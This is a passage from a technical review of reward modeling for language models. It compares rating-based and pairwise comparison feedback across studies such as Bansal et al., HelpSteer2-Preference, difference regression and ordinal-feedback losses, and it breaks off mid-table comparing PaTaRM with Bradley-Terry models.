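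The last experiment tests whether the effect appears when the policy itself is trained. The researchers used rejection-sampling fine-tuning: they selected the best of 64 responses to each of 5,000 instructions with each reward model, fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected responses, and sampled one response per test instruction from each resulting policy. Judged by comparisons, the win rate rose from 36.9% for the original model to 42.0% with the rating-trained reward model and 43.3% with the comparison-trained one. Judged by ratings, it rose from 41.9% to 44.0% and 43.0%, respectively. Bansal and colleagues read this as a sign that the inconsistency persists. The effect is in the same direction as before, but an interaction of 2.3 points is too small to distinguish from zero, and which reward model was used mattered much less than whether one was used at all. This result is the closest of the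 four to practice, since developers usually train their policies, but it is also the weakest. Full reinforcement learning might widen the gap again, because it changes the policy more than a single round of selection and fine-tuning does.

None of these controls addresses the most serious problem, which is that GPT-3.5 both produced the training labels and judged the responses. Its ratings and comparisons have different biases, some of which could come from differences between the two prompts, such as whether they involve written reasoning. A reward model trained on the ratings learns the biases of the rating prompt, and best-of-64 then selects responses that score well under those biases. If GPT-3.5 rates the selected responses, the rating-trained policy should win even if the biases have nothing to do with how people rate. The same holds for comparisons. The conversion control doesn't solve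 this problem, because the converted ratings still contain the biases of the rating prompt.

The three GPT-3.5 experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that a reward model can learn patterns specific to one feedback format, and that using the model to select responses lets a judge asked in the same format detect those patterns. This is still a failure of transfer, and it matters to anyone who trains and evaluates with the same language model.

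Only in the human evaluation did the training labels and the judgments of the policies come from different sources. GPT-3.5 supplied the labels and people judged the policies, so an interaction could appear only if people and GPT-3.5 shared some of the differences between rating and comparing. They may, for instance if both give more weight to detail when two responses are side by side. But nearly all the effect in this test is in one column, and the margin of error includes zero. No reward model in the study learned from human labels, so the test also doesn't show whether one trained on people's ratings would predict people's comparisons.

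## Ratings and comparisons from the same session: HelpSteer2-Preference

Ratings and comparisons agree far better when the same people give both in one sitting. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released an NVIDIA dataset collected this way. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference, whereas Bansal and colleagues found 60% disagreement between the formats. Reward models trained on each format also did about equally well on a benchmark of pairwise choices. Both results are encouraging for transfer, but several features of the collection push the two formats towards agreement, and the benchmark does not contain the annotators' own held-out comparisons.

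### Collecting and filtering the labels

Each task showed an annotator a prompt and two responses from different sources, mostly language models. The annotator first rated each response on five-point scales (stored as 0 to 4) for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then chose one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" and wrote a justification. Annotators could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. The only alternative to choosing a response was to declare that neither was valid, which the guidelines reserved for egregious failures.

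Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers coded each preference from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), excluding 0. For each pair, they kept the three most similar preferences. They discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Suppose four annotators answer −3, 1, 2 and 2. The three most similar answers are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67, so the final label is 2, or "Response 2 is better". The answer from the annotator who strongly preferred Response 1 does not affect the label. If the answers are −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three span four points, so the pair is discarded. Answers of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair is labelled a tie even though no annotator chose one.

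The researchers excluded the roughly 10% of pairs that failed the span rule and the 22% of the remainder that averaged to 0. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

The ratings, introduced in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), went through a similar filter. When the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, the researchers recruited two more. They kept the three ratings in closest agreement and removed the roughly 10% of samples in which even those were too far apart. In total, they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

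### How closely the formats agree

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct most of the agreement table. The first column below is calculated from them, and the second repeats the human results of Bansal and colleagues.

| | HelpSteer2-Preference | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Winner in both formats | 66% | 41.5% |
| Tie in both formats | 15% | 13.3% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparisons | 12% | 27.5% |
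| Winner in ratings, tie in comparisons | 7% | 17.5% |

Flips must be rare among the 66%. If rating differences and preferences are both roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.90 implies flips on about 2% of all pairs, compared with 14.2% in the earlier study. Stronger preferences also tended to come with larger rating gaps. The helpfulness gap was one point for 58.0% of slight preferences, and three or four points for 93.4% of strong ones.

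Most of the remaining disagreement comes from pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. In 45.5% of these, the annotators still had a consistent preference (the final label was not 0). Wang and colleagues see this as support for their view that a five-point scale is too coarse. Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is clearer or better formatted. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" is meant for such cases, where the responses do not differ in correctness or in following instructions and the choice rests on minor differences in clarity and formatting.

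But the 45.5% figure overstates how often the rating scale misses a real preference. If three annotators see no difference and each picks a "slightly better" option at random, all three will choose the same response a quarter of the time, and the pair will get a winner. With five annotators, at least three must agree, so keeping the three most similar answers always produces a winner. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 annotators per sample. If each sample had either three or five, random choices would produce a "consistent" preference on up to about 40% of tied pairs.

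The guidelines themselves could also make the comparisons more consistent. They told annotators to prefer the shorter answer if two responses were otherwise equal, so a reward model trained on those comparisons could learn a preference for brevity that came from a tie-breaking rule. Adding the comparisons to the ratings improved the reward model, which is better evidence that the comparisons contain information that the ratings lack.

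### Why the agreement is so high

In HelpSteer2-Preference, several things that differed between formats in the 2023 study were the same. One annotator gave both the ratings and the comparison, so differences in strictness between annotators cancelled out. The annotator also saw both responses before finishing the ratings, so if one response revealed an omission in the other, the omission could lower that response's rating as well as decide the comparison.

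The HelpSteer2 ratings suggest that annotators scored the responses relative to each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in helpfulness lies between prompts. In the original HelpSteer dataset, where a single annotator rated each response independently, the share was 0.26. In HelpSteer2 it was close to zero, so the prompt barely predicts how high its two ratings will be. We would expect this if annotators used the scale to separate the two responses in front of them. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and sources of responses. HelpSteer's responses all came from one model, whereas HelpSteer2 paired outputs from different sources, including people and models with 8 to 340 billion parameters. Larger differences within a pair would also reduce the between-prompt share.

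Those larger differences make agreement easier in any case. The pairs in the 2023 study all came from one model, Alpaca, and were more likely to be affected by random error.

The order of the questions also matters, because an annotator who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 will hesitate to prefer the one rated 2. The comparison may then partly reflect the annotator's wish to be consistent rather than a fresh judgement. The collection process already encouraged consistency by having annotators rate the responses in sequence, partly so that a much better response would receive a much higher score.

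Annotators' errors can also carry over from one format to the other. Response 2 won 41.6% of comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5%. In the ratings, Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%. Response 2 may have come from stronger models more often. But if annotators tended to favour whichever response they read last, that bias shifted both formats by about 5 points and would count as agreement between them.

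Filtering also removed many of the pairs on which the formats might have diverged. Agreement between annotators on the raw preferences was only 0.489 in weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing outliers and disputed pairs raised it to 0.843, and then removing ties raised it to 0.878. If the raw figure is treated as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three would have a reliability of about 0.74. Its correlation with another measure, even a perfectly reliable one, could then be at most 0.86 if the errors in the two are independent. The observed correlation of 0.90 is higher, so filtering, shared errors or both must have raised it. The researchers don't report the correlation for unfiltered labels.

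The agreement still shows that people can express nearly the same preferences in both formats under favourable conditions. But because all those conditions held at once, we can't tell from this dataset which of them matters most, or whether ratings from people who see only one response would predict the choices of people who see two.

### Weighting comparisons by their strength

A plain Bradley-Terry loss discards the difference between "slightly better" and "much better". Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using it. Write *m* for the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, *a* for the chosen response and *b* for the rejected one. The margin loss, which Meta had used for its Llama 2 models, subtracts the strength from the reward gap:

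margin loss = −log σ( *r(x, a)* − *r(x, b)* − *m* ).

The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength:

scaled loss = −*m* · log σ( *r(x, a)* − *r(x, b)* ).

Suppose annotators called the chosen response "much better" and the model correctly scores it higher than the rejected one, by 1 point. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13, because the margin loss targets a gap of about 3. If the model instead scores the chosen response 3 points lower, the losses are 3.05, 9.15 and 6.00. The scaled loss penalises this serious error most heavily, without requiring a particular reward gap for each label. It has the same effect as training on a "much better" pair three times. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss may also be less sensitive to annotation errors, since annotators are more likely to pick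 the wrong response when the difference is slight.

Weighting by strength also changes what the reward measures. If, across many similar pairs, annotators slightly prefer a cautious answer 60% of the time and strongly prefer a bold one 40% of the time, the plain loss gives the cautious answer the higher reward because it wins more often. The scaled loss gives the bold answer the higher reward, because its weight is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the cautious answer. The bold answer would probably also have the higher average rating, because ratings also reflect the size of each difference. The scaled loss therefore brings a comparison-trained model closer to a rating-trained one.

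The weights 1, 2 and 3 are still arbitrary. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) object that neither loss follows from a model of how annotators choose a strength. Their reward model learns a set of thresholds along with the rewards. A gap between two responses' rewards that exceeds the highest threshold corresponds to the strongest label, a gap just below that threshold to the next strongest, and so on, with a band around zero for ties. They report results as good as or better than those of the fixed-weight methods across several benchmarks, and their models predict the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time.

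### Rating-trained models on a pairwise benchmark

For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an older Meta model, and scored them on RewardBench. This benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model is correct when it gives the chosen response the higher reward, regardless of the format it was trained on. The overall score averages accuracy across four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Hard chat, which requires telling a great answer from a good one, is closest to what the annotators were judging.

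| Training data and loss | Overall | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes, regression | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only, regression | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons, scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then the ratings converted to pairs, scaled | 92.9 | 84.2 |

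A model trained only on helpfulness ratings did slightly better on pairwise choices than the best model trained only on comparisons (93.0 against 92.7). Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotations, including preference strength. That seems right for these data, and data quality matters far more. In the earlier HelpSteer2 experiments, a Llama 3 70B model scored 88.8 after training on HelpSteer2 ratings and 66.1 after training on the noisier ratings in the original HelpSteer.

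The small differences in the table are less certain. With 2,985 prompts and an accuracy near 93%, each score has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each method, evaluated up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. This raises all the scores and makes a 0.3-point gap too small to be meaningful. Even the scaled loss's 1.2-point advantage over the plain loss is somewhat uncertain, although the advantage is larger in hard chat, at 3.2 points.

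The training sets also differed in size. The regression model learned from about 20,000 ratings, including those of pairs with equal scores, while the comparison-trained models learned from 6,766 pairs.

More importantly, RewardBench tests pairwise choice but not agreement with these annotators' comparisons. Many of its labels depend on whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a model should refuse a request, and the feedback format should make little difference to those judgements. Some hard-chat labels came from GPT-4. A rival reward model whose training data included GPT-4 judgements beat NVIDIA's best model by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the subsets with GPT-4 labels, but by at most 2.2 points on those with human labels. Wang and colleagues don't report how well the regression model predicts the 352 held-out preference pairs, which would be the strict test of transfer.

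An optional part of RewardBench, which draws on older preference datasets, is a slightly closer test. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 66.5 on it after training on HelpSteer2 ratings and 68.8 after training on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected. The gap is small, and the test probably favours HH-RLHF because some of its data come from the same collection. Both scores are low, so either the old labels are noisy or neither training set captures the preferences in them.

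### What the comparisons add to the ratings

Training the helpfulness regression model further on comparisons with the scaled loss raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. Training it further on the same ratings converted to pairs did not improve the score, which was 92.9. Wang and colleagues also report that converted ratings were "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models in early experiments. They suspect that annotators who score responses individually have different expectations from those who rank them.

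This is compatible with the 0.90 correlation, despite the apparent tension. Converting ratings into preferences discards every tied pair, which is where comparisons can add information. The starting model had also already been trained on the ratings, so it had little more to learn from them, whereas the comparisons were new judgements. A second round of ratings from the same annotators might also have helped, simply by reducing noise. Isolating the effect of format would require training on converted ratings and on comparisons, each from the same untrained starting point. The published ablation doesn't include that pair of runs.

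The benefit also depends on the order of training. Training on comparisons first and ratings afterwards gave 92.2, lower than training on ratings alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the regression starting with very large errors, because rewards from a Bradley-Terry model can range from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4.

Researchers still convert these ratings into preference pairs. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) labels the higher-rated HelpSteer2 response as chosen and the other as rejected. Its method improved results least on HelpSteer2. The researchers suggest this is because the dataset has only two responses per prompt, so they could not select a pair with a large quality gap.

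### Policies trained from each format

Wang and colleagues further adjusted the combined reward model's weights, which brought its RewardBench score to 94.1, and then used the model to train their main reinforcement-learning policies. An appendix describes two pairs of policies trained from rating data. One pair used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and the other used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

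GPT-4 models judged the answers in MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard. In MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the other two, it compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The results can therefore be grouped by judging format, although the researchers did not design the evaluations to test format.

| | MT-Bench (rating) | AlpacaEval 2 (comparison) | Arena Hard (comparison) |
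|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO on ratings converted to pairs | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| PPO with the combined reward model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| PPO with a rating-trained reward model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 |

The policies trained with preference data lead the others by 5 to 9 points under comparisons but are almost level with them under ratings. No rating-trained policy wins under ratings, so the pattern could come from a coarse rating scale compressing a real lead. More surprisingly, whether training helped at all depends on the benchmark. Relative to the starting model, DPO on converted ratings raised the MT-Bench score by 0.39 but lowered both comparison scores.

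That conflict can't be attributed to format alone. The three benchmarks use different prompts, and more than half of Arena Hard's are coding problems, which HelpSteer2 mostly left out. The researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoint to keep, which favours high scores on that benchmark. In the PPO experiment, the two reward models had different base models, and the combined one was trained on ratings as well as comparisons. No people judged these policies, so the dataset provides no human two-by-two test.

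### Successor datasets

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was more than four times as large, with 40,476 pairs covering general questions, science, code and 13 natural languages other than English. Annotators again rated each response before stating a preference, and the researchers kept the same filtering and the scaled loss. The guidelines asked annotators not to mention the other response when explaining a helpfulness score. This may have made the ratings somewhat more independent, but annotators could still see both responses. The paper does not repeat the matched test, since it reports no reward model trained on these ratings alongside those trained on comparisons.

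The larger dataset also shows a weakness of strength labels. Annotators from one vendor most often chose "better" for one of the two responses, while those from a second vendor, who handled the multilingual prompts, gave labels clustered around a tie. Easier prompts could explain this, but so could how the vendors trained their annotators. In that case, the scaled loss gives more weight to one vendor's annotators only because they use stronger labels.

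Wang and colleagues now call RewardBench "no longer relevant". The best models exceed 95% on it, and the formatting of some chosen answers gives them away. They switched to RM-Bench, where the responses in a pair can differ by as little as one word, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can identify the correct answer. The combined model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored 70.7% on RM-Bench and 66.9% on JudgeBench. A newer Llama model trained on the HelpSteer2 comparisons alone scored 77.3% and 68.6%. The newer base model may explain the difference, but combining ratings with comparisons has not been shown to help on these harder tests.

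Higher accuracy did not guarantee a better policy either. The reward model trained on multilingual comparisons had the best RM-Bench score among the conventional models, 82.4%, against 79.9% for the one trained on English comparisons. But the policy trained with the multilingual reward model scored only 69.8 on Arena Hard, against 87.0 for the policy trained with the English one. A 2.5-point gap between reward models, larger than nearly all the format differences in the 2024 experiment, is therefore weak evidence of which one will train the better policy.

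The closest matched experiment since then changed the loss and kept the labels fixed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs with unequal ratings, with either a regression or a Bradley-Terry loss. When each model selected the best 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts, the regression model's selection had a mean rating 0.18 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale. Neither the training nor the test used people's stated comparisons, so this result is about how well each loss uses ratings.

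Other recent datasets could support a direct test. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on whether AI agents disclose sensitive information, chose between two responses and marked each one for leaks and omissions. However, both of its reward methods are pairwise. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) converted written feedback into yes-or-no judgements on specific principles, such as whether the information is accurate. No dataset yet has the same people rate some responses alone and compare others side by side, with enough repeated judgements to measure the noise in each format.

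## Rating data trained with a pairwise loss

Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons can disagree even if the underlying judgements agree perfectly, because developers usually train them with different losses. Training on ratings with a pairwise loss helps to separate the effect of the loss from that of the judgements, because only the loss changes. Suppose that a model trained on ratings by regression predicts 65% of held-out comparisons, a model trained on differences between the same ratings predicts 68%, and a comparison-trained control predicts 75%. The loss then accounts for 3 points of the 10-point gap. The other 7 come from the judgements, including any preferences that the rating scale was too coarse to record. Bansal and colleagues' conversion control left most of the format interaction in place, which suggests that the judgements matter more than the loss, but the control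 was too small to be conclusive.

Developers already convert ratings into pairs for practical reasons. The creators of UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4 ratings, turned the ratings into preference pairs and trained a reward model on them with a Bradley-Terry loss. Lee and colleagues note that such conversions have helped in some studies and not in others, and they ask what decides the outcome. They compare two losses on the same ratings. The first is the usual regression loss, here called score regression. The second, difference regression, takes two responses to the same prompt, with ratings *h*₁ and *h*₂, and fits the gap between them:

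( [*r(x, y*₁*)* − *r(x, y*₂*)*] − [*h*₁ − *h*₂] )².

Difference regression uses the size of the rating gap, which a plain Bradley-Terry loss discards. Adding the same constant to all rewards on a prompt changes neither loss.

### A shift shared by all responses to a prompt

Lee and colleagues assume that the expected rating of a response has two parts:

expected rating = *f(x, y)* + *b(x)*.

The reward model can learn the first part, *f*. The second, *b*, is a shift that depends only on the prompt and can take any form. A hard question may lower the rating of every answer to it, and a strict annotator who rates all the answers has the same effect. The observed rating is the sum of *f* and *b* plus random noise. The shift doesn't affect which response is best, but score regression has to fit it. A model that can't represent the shift will distort *f* to compensate.

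Four ratings are enough to show the distortion. Suppose the reward model's only input is how detailed each response is. The responses to the first prompt have detail values of 0 and 1 and ratings of 5 and 6. The second prompt is harder, so its responses are more detailed but less successful, with detail values of 2 and 3 and ratings of 2 and 3.

| | Feature | Rating | Score regression | Difference regression |
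|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, worse response | 0 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Prompt 1, better response | 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, worse response | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Prompt 2, better response | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Correlation with ratings | | | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Pairs in the right order | | | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Score regression fits a line with an intercept to all four ratings and gets a slope of −1, because the drop in ratings between the prompts outweighs the rise within each one. It therefore picks the worse response on both prompts, and more ratings with the same pattern would not help. Within each prompt, the rating rises by one point for each unit of the feature, so difference regression gets a slope of +1 and picks the better response both times. In Lee and colleagues' terms, *f* is the feature value and *b* is 5 on the first prompt and 0 on the second.

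The first model gets every comparison wrong, even though the ratings order both pairs correctly. The errors come entirely from the loss and the limits of the model, but an evaluator who saw them might conclude that people's ratings contradict their comparisons.

Those limits matter because a line with a separate intercept for each prompt would also have a slope of +1. A large language model trained as a reward model takes the prompt as input and can learn that some questions get low ratings, so we would expect the problem to affect it less than it affects a straight line. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's result on HelpSteer fits this expectation, because dropping the prompt-level term from the loss barely improved accuracy on same-prompt pairs.

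### The two error bounds

Lee and colleagues derive bounds on each method's error from *N*ₓ prompts with several rated responses each, *N* ratings in all. They measure error as the mean squared difference between predicted and true rewards, after subtracting each prompt's average from both, so only gaps within a prompt count. If the reward model is one of a finite set of candidates, the bounds are, up to constant factors:

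score regression: 2ε + [ (*F*² + *FR*) / *N*ₓ + σ² / *N* ] · *L*

difference regression: [ *F*² / *N*ₓ + (σ² + *FR*) / *N* ] · *L*

Here ε is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate can achieve against the expected rating, including the shift. *F* is the largest reward a candidate can output, *R* is the largest possible rating, and σ² is the variance of the noise. *L* grows slowly with the number of candidates and the confidence required.

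The guarantee for score regression, unlike the one for difference regression, includes an error that no amount of data removes, because no candidate can fit the shift. Collecting more responses per prompt also reduces the *FR* term for difference regression, while score regression needs more prompts. If the four ratings above were the whole population, ε would be 1.25, the actual error of score regression would be 1 and that of difference regression would be 0. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so a larger bound does not prove that a method does worse on a given dataset.

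### When absolute ratings help

For linear models, which compute the reward as a weighted sum of known features, neither loss is always better. Score regression can learn from differences between prompts, which are informative when no shift corrupts them.

Suppose there is no shift and the true rating equals the feature value. One prompt has responses with values 1.0 and 1.2, and another has 4.0 and 4.2. Annotators misjudge each response by 0.2, rating the first pair 1.2 and 1.0 and the second 4.2 and 4.0. Both within-prompt differences point the wrong way, so difference regression finds a slope of −1. Score regression also uses the differences between prompts, where higher features go with higher ratings, so it finds a slope of 0.99 and picks the better response on both prompts. Differencing removed the shift in the earlier example, but here it removes the difference between prompts, which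 is most of the signal, and leaves the noise in.

The linear bounds reflect this trade-off. The bound for score regression has error terms caused by the shift, which the bound for difference regression lacks. Both have a term proportional to α²/*N*², where α is large if the data rarely vary in some direction that the model has to learn. For score regression, α depends on variation among all responses, while for difference regression it depends on variation within prompts. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the feature is 1 for a common kind of response and 2 for a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up 1% of responses, only about 2% of pairs contain both kinds, and α² is 13 times larger for difference regression. The α²/*N*² term shrinks quickly as data accumulate, so it matters mostly in small datasets.

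Lee and colleagues simulated how large a shift has to be before difference regression outperforms score regression. They sampled 200 prompts with eight responses each, and only 2% of responses were of the informative kind. They measured regret, the true reward lost by not choosing the best response, on a scale where the true reward typically varies by about 1. With no shift, score regression had 0.004 less regret than difference regression. With a shift a quarter as large as the true reward, difference regression had 0.001 less regret, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Its advantage was 0.019 when the shift was half as large as the true reward and 0.25 when it was twice as large.

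Using difference regression when it was unnecessary therefore added very little regret in this simulation, while using score regression when there was a large shift added a lot. The exception was data that lacked the informative kind of pair. There, difference regression had 0.57 to 0.84 more regret because it had no pairs from which to learn what mattered.

Developers who don't know which case they are in can train on a weighted mixture of the two losses and choose the weight that best predicts rating differences on held-out prompts. When Lee and colleagues did this, the result was close to that of the better loss unless the informative responses were missing altogether.

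### Tests on language-model responses

Lee and colleagues' larger test used 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets, with 1,000 responses to each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model. Three released reward models scored the responses in place of human raters. The researchers trained linear scorers on the language model's internal representation of each response, using 800 prompts and between 2 and 512 scored responses per prompt. Each scorer then chose one of the 1,000 responses for each of the remaining 200 prompts.

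With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, difference regression had lower regret for all three reward models. At 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer responses it had no clear advantage across all three, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the better loss depends on how much supervision each prompt has. This is a serious limitation for human data, because annotators rarely rate 64 responses to one prompt, and HelpSteer2, for example, has two per prompt.

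The source of the scores also matters. If they come from a released reward model trained on comparisons, their overall level on each prompt is partly arbitrary, which would create shifts that difference regression removes. Human ratings may contain smaller shifts, or errors that differencing cannot remove, such as when a strict worker rates one response in a pair and a lenient worker rates the other.

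The second test used competition mathematics. A search program explored partial solutions to 1,000 problems and valued each step by how often solutions continuing from it reached the right answer. A hard problem lowers the value of every step, so a prompt-level shift occurs naturally in this data. One set of models learned the values by regression, while the other used a Bradley-Terry loss to learn preferences between steps derived from the same values. Each model then guided a new search on 100 test problems.

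The preference-trained models solved 16 problems against 15 with a linear scorer, and 13 against 10 with a small neural network. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 or 4 problems, and Lee and colleagues ran one search per model, so both differences are weak evidence.

Neither test used ratings or comparisons from people. Together with the theory, the tests show that the loss alone can make a rating-trained model fail on pairs, but they do not show how much of any mismatch observed in human data is due to the loss.

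### Comparisons with strengths and ties

Developers can also lose information when they reduce graded comparisons to binary choices. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four levels of preference strength for Llama 3, treated the top two as the same in training and discarded the rest.

Liu and colleagues instead give each label a number *z* between 0 and 1. A clear win for the first response is 1, a slight win 0.75, a tie 0.5, and so on down to 0. With Δ for the first response's reward minus the second's, the loss is

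−*z* · log σ(Δ) − (1 − *z*) · log σ(−Δ).

If *z* is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a slight win, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.10, where σ(Δ) equals 0.75. For a tie, it is lowest at a gap of 0. The model can therefore learn from ties, and a slight preference stops pushing the two rewards apart once the gap reaches 1.10. The scaled loss used for HelpSteer2-Preference gives slight preferences less weight but sets no target for the gap.

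The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Under this assumption, finer labels are less noisy. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response, binary labels are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. A three-level label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 has the same average but a variance of only 0.06.

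To test this, Liu and colleagues took a set of preference pairs and replaced its labels with simulated ones sampled from a strong reward model's scores. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 76.7% on RewardBench after training on binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 82.4% with binary labels and 85.8% with either three or five levels. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains were less than half a percentage point.

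The evidence for ties is weaker. Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. Accuracy on the held-out pairs was higher with 25%, 50% or 75% ties than with none. Among the mixtures, the Llama model scored highest on RewardBench with 75% ties and lowest with 50%. The Gemma model's score rose with 25% ties but fell slightly below its starting point with 50% and 75%. Training on ties alone failed because a model can fit every label by giving all responses the same reward.

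Simulated labels satisfy the assumption by construction, but human labels may not. "Slightly better" can mean that the difference is small or that people would disagree about it. If one of two correct answers has a typo, nearly everyone may call the other slightly better. The label would then be 0.75, although almost 100% of people share the preference. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. This would make the label fit the loss, but annotators would then be predicting other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. Their experiments include no ratings and no human annotators who were given that instruction.

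### Does only the order matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that none of these gap sizes is essential. If a reward model puts all responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency, its rewards are an increasing function of the true rewards, so both give the highest reward to the same response. On this view, a rating-trained model and a comparison-trained model are interchangeable whenever they order responses the same way, even if their rewards differ.

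The argument also leaves the choice of loss open. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on single responses, labelled by whether each had won or lost its comparison, and used its output as the reward. This reverses the conversion that Lee and colleagues studied, because the data are comparisons but the loss is computed on one response at a time. Sun and colleagues tested the classifier with six base language models and two sets of Anthropic prompts, using existing reward models as simulated annotators and selecting the best of 500 responses. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier was more robust at higher error rates. Those rates are more likely with human annotators, given how often people reverse their own choices.

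For best-of-n the argument holds, and order within each prompt is enough. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to selection of this kind and to similar one-step decisions. It fails for reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The optimal policy there, which Liu and colleagues also use, gives a response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) · exp( *r(x, y)* / β ),

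where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and β is 1. A reward gap of 1 raises the better response to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. The two reward models agree on the order but produce different policies.

The rewards of a Bradley-Terry model can span a far wider range than the ratings do, as they did with HelpSteer2. This matters when testing the effect of format. With the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy trained on the wider range would usually move further. A difference between the policies could then come from the scale of the rewards rather than the format. A fair test would adjust the penalty so that both policies move equally far.

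Even after rescaling, two reward functions that rank responses in the same order can favor different policies. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 6 and 10. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 6, and one that gives the best and the worst equally often averages 5. Squaring the rewards preserves their order but changes the averages to 36 and 50, so the second policy now scores higher. The gaps between rewards therefore matter when a policy can't give the best response every time.

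No trained model is perfectly order-consistent. Two models may each misorder 20% of pairs, one mostly on near-ties and the other mostly on pairs where one response is far worse. Both have the same order accuracy, but the second model's errors will be much worse for users. Ratings and preference strengths help distinguish the two models, so they are worth collecting even if the reward model is only used to rank responses.

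More fundamentally, the order-consistency argument assumes that responses have one true order. If people rate one response higher but choose the other when they see both, no increasing function turns one set of preferences into the other. Order consistency explains why different reward scales can be harmless, but it doesn't show that reversed preferences are.

Sun and colleagues' order extends across prompts, so they also tried comparing answers to different prompts. Such comparisons can show how reward levels differ between prompts, which same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. The resulting reward models selected better responses, most clearly where two answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. But the simulated annotator scored every answer on a single scale, and people may find it much harder to say whether a poem is better than a proof.

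### A single-response scorer trained on pairs

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that produces something like a rating, although its preference data contain only pairs. The model reads one response, writes criteria suited to the prompt and scores the response against them. After supervised training, reinforcement learning teaches it to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The model scores each response in a pair several times. It is rewarded for a score it gives the chosen response only if that score exceeds the rejected response's average, and for a score it gives the rejected response only if that score falls below the chosen response's average. If the rejected response averages 6 and the chosen one receives 8, 7 and 5, the model is rewarded for the 8 and the 7.

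Jian and colleagues compared PaTaRM with Bradley-Terry models trained on the same data and built on the same base models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Accuracy | Untrained base | Bradley-Terry | PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 8B | 78.1 | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench, 14B | 81.9 | 89.9 | 87.2 |
| RM-Bench, 8B | 71.0 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| RM-Bench, 14B | 73.2 | 70.9 | 80.3 |

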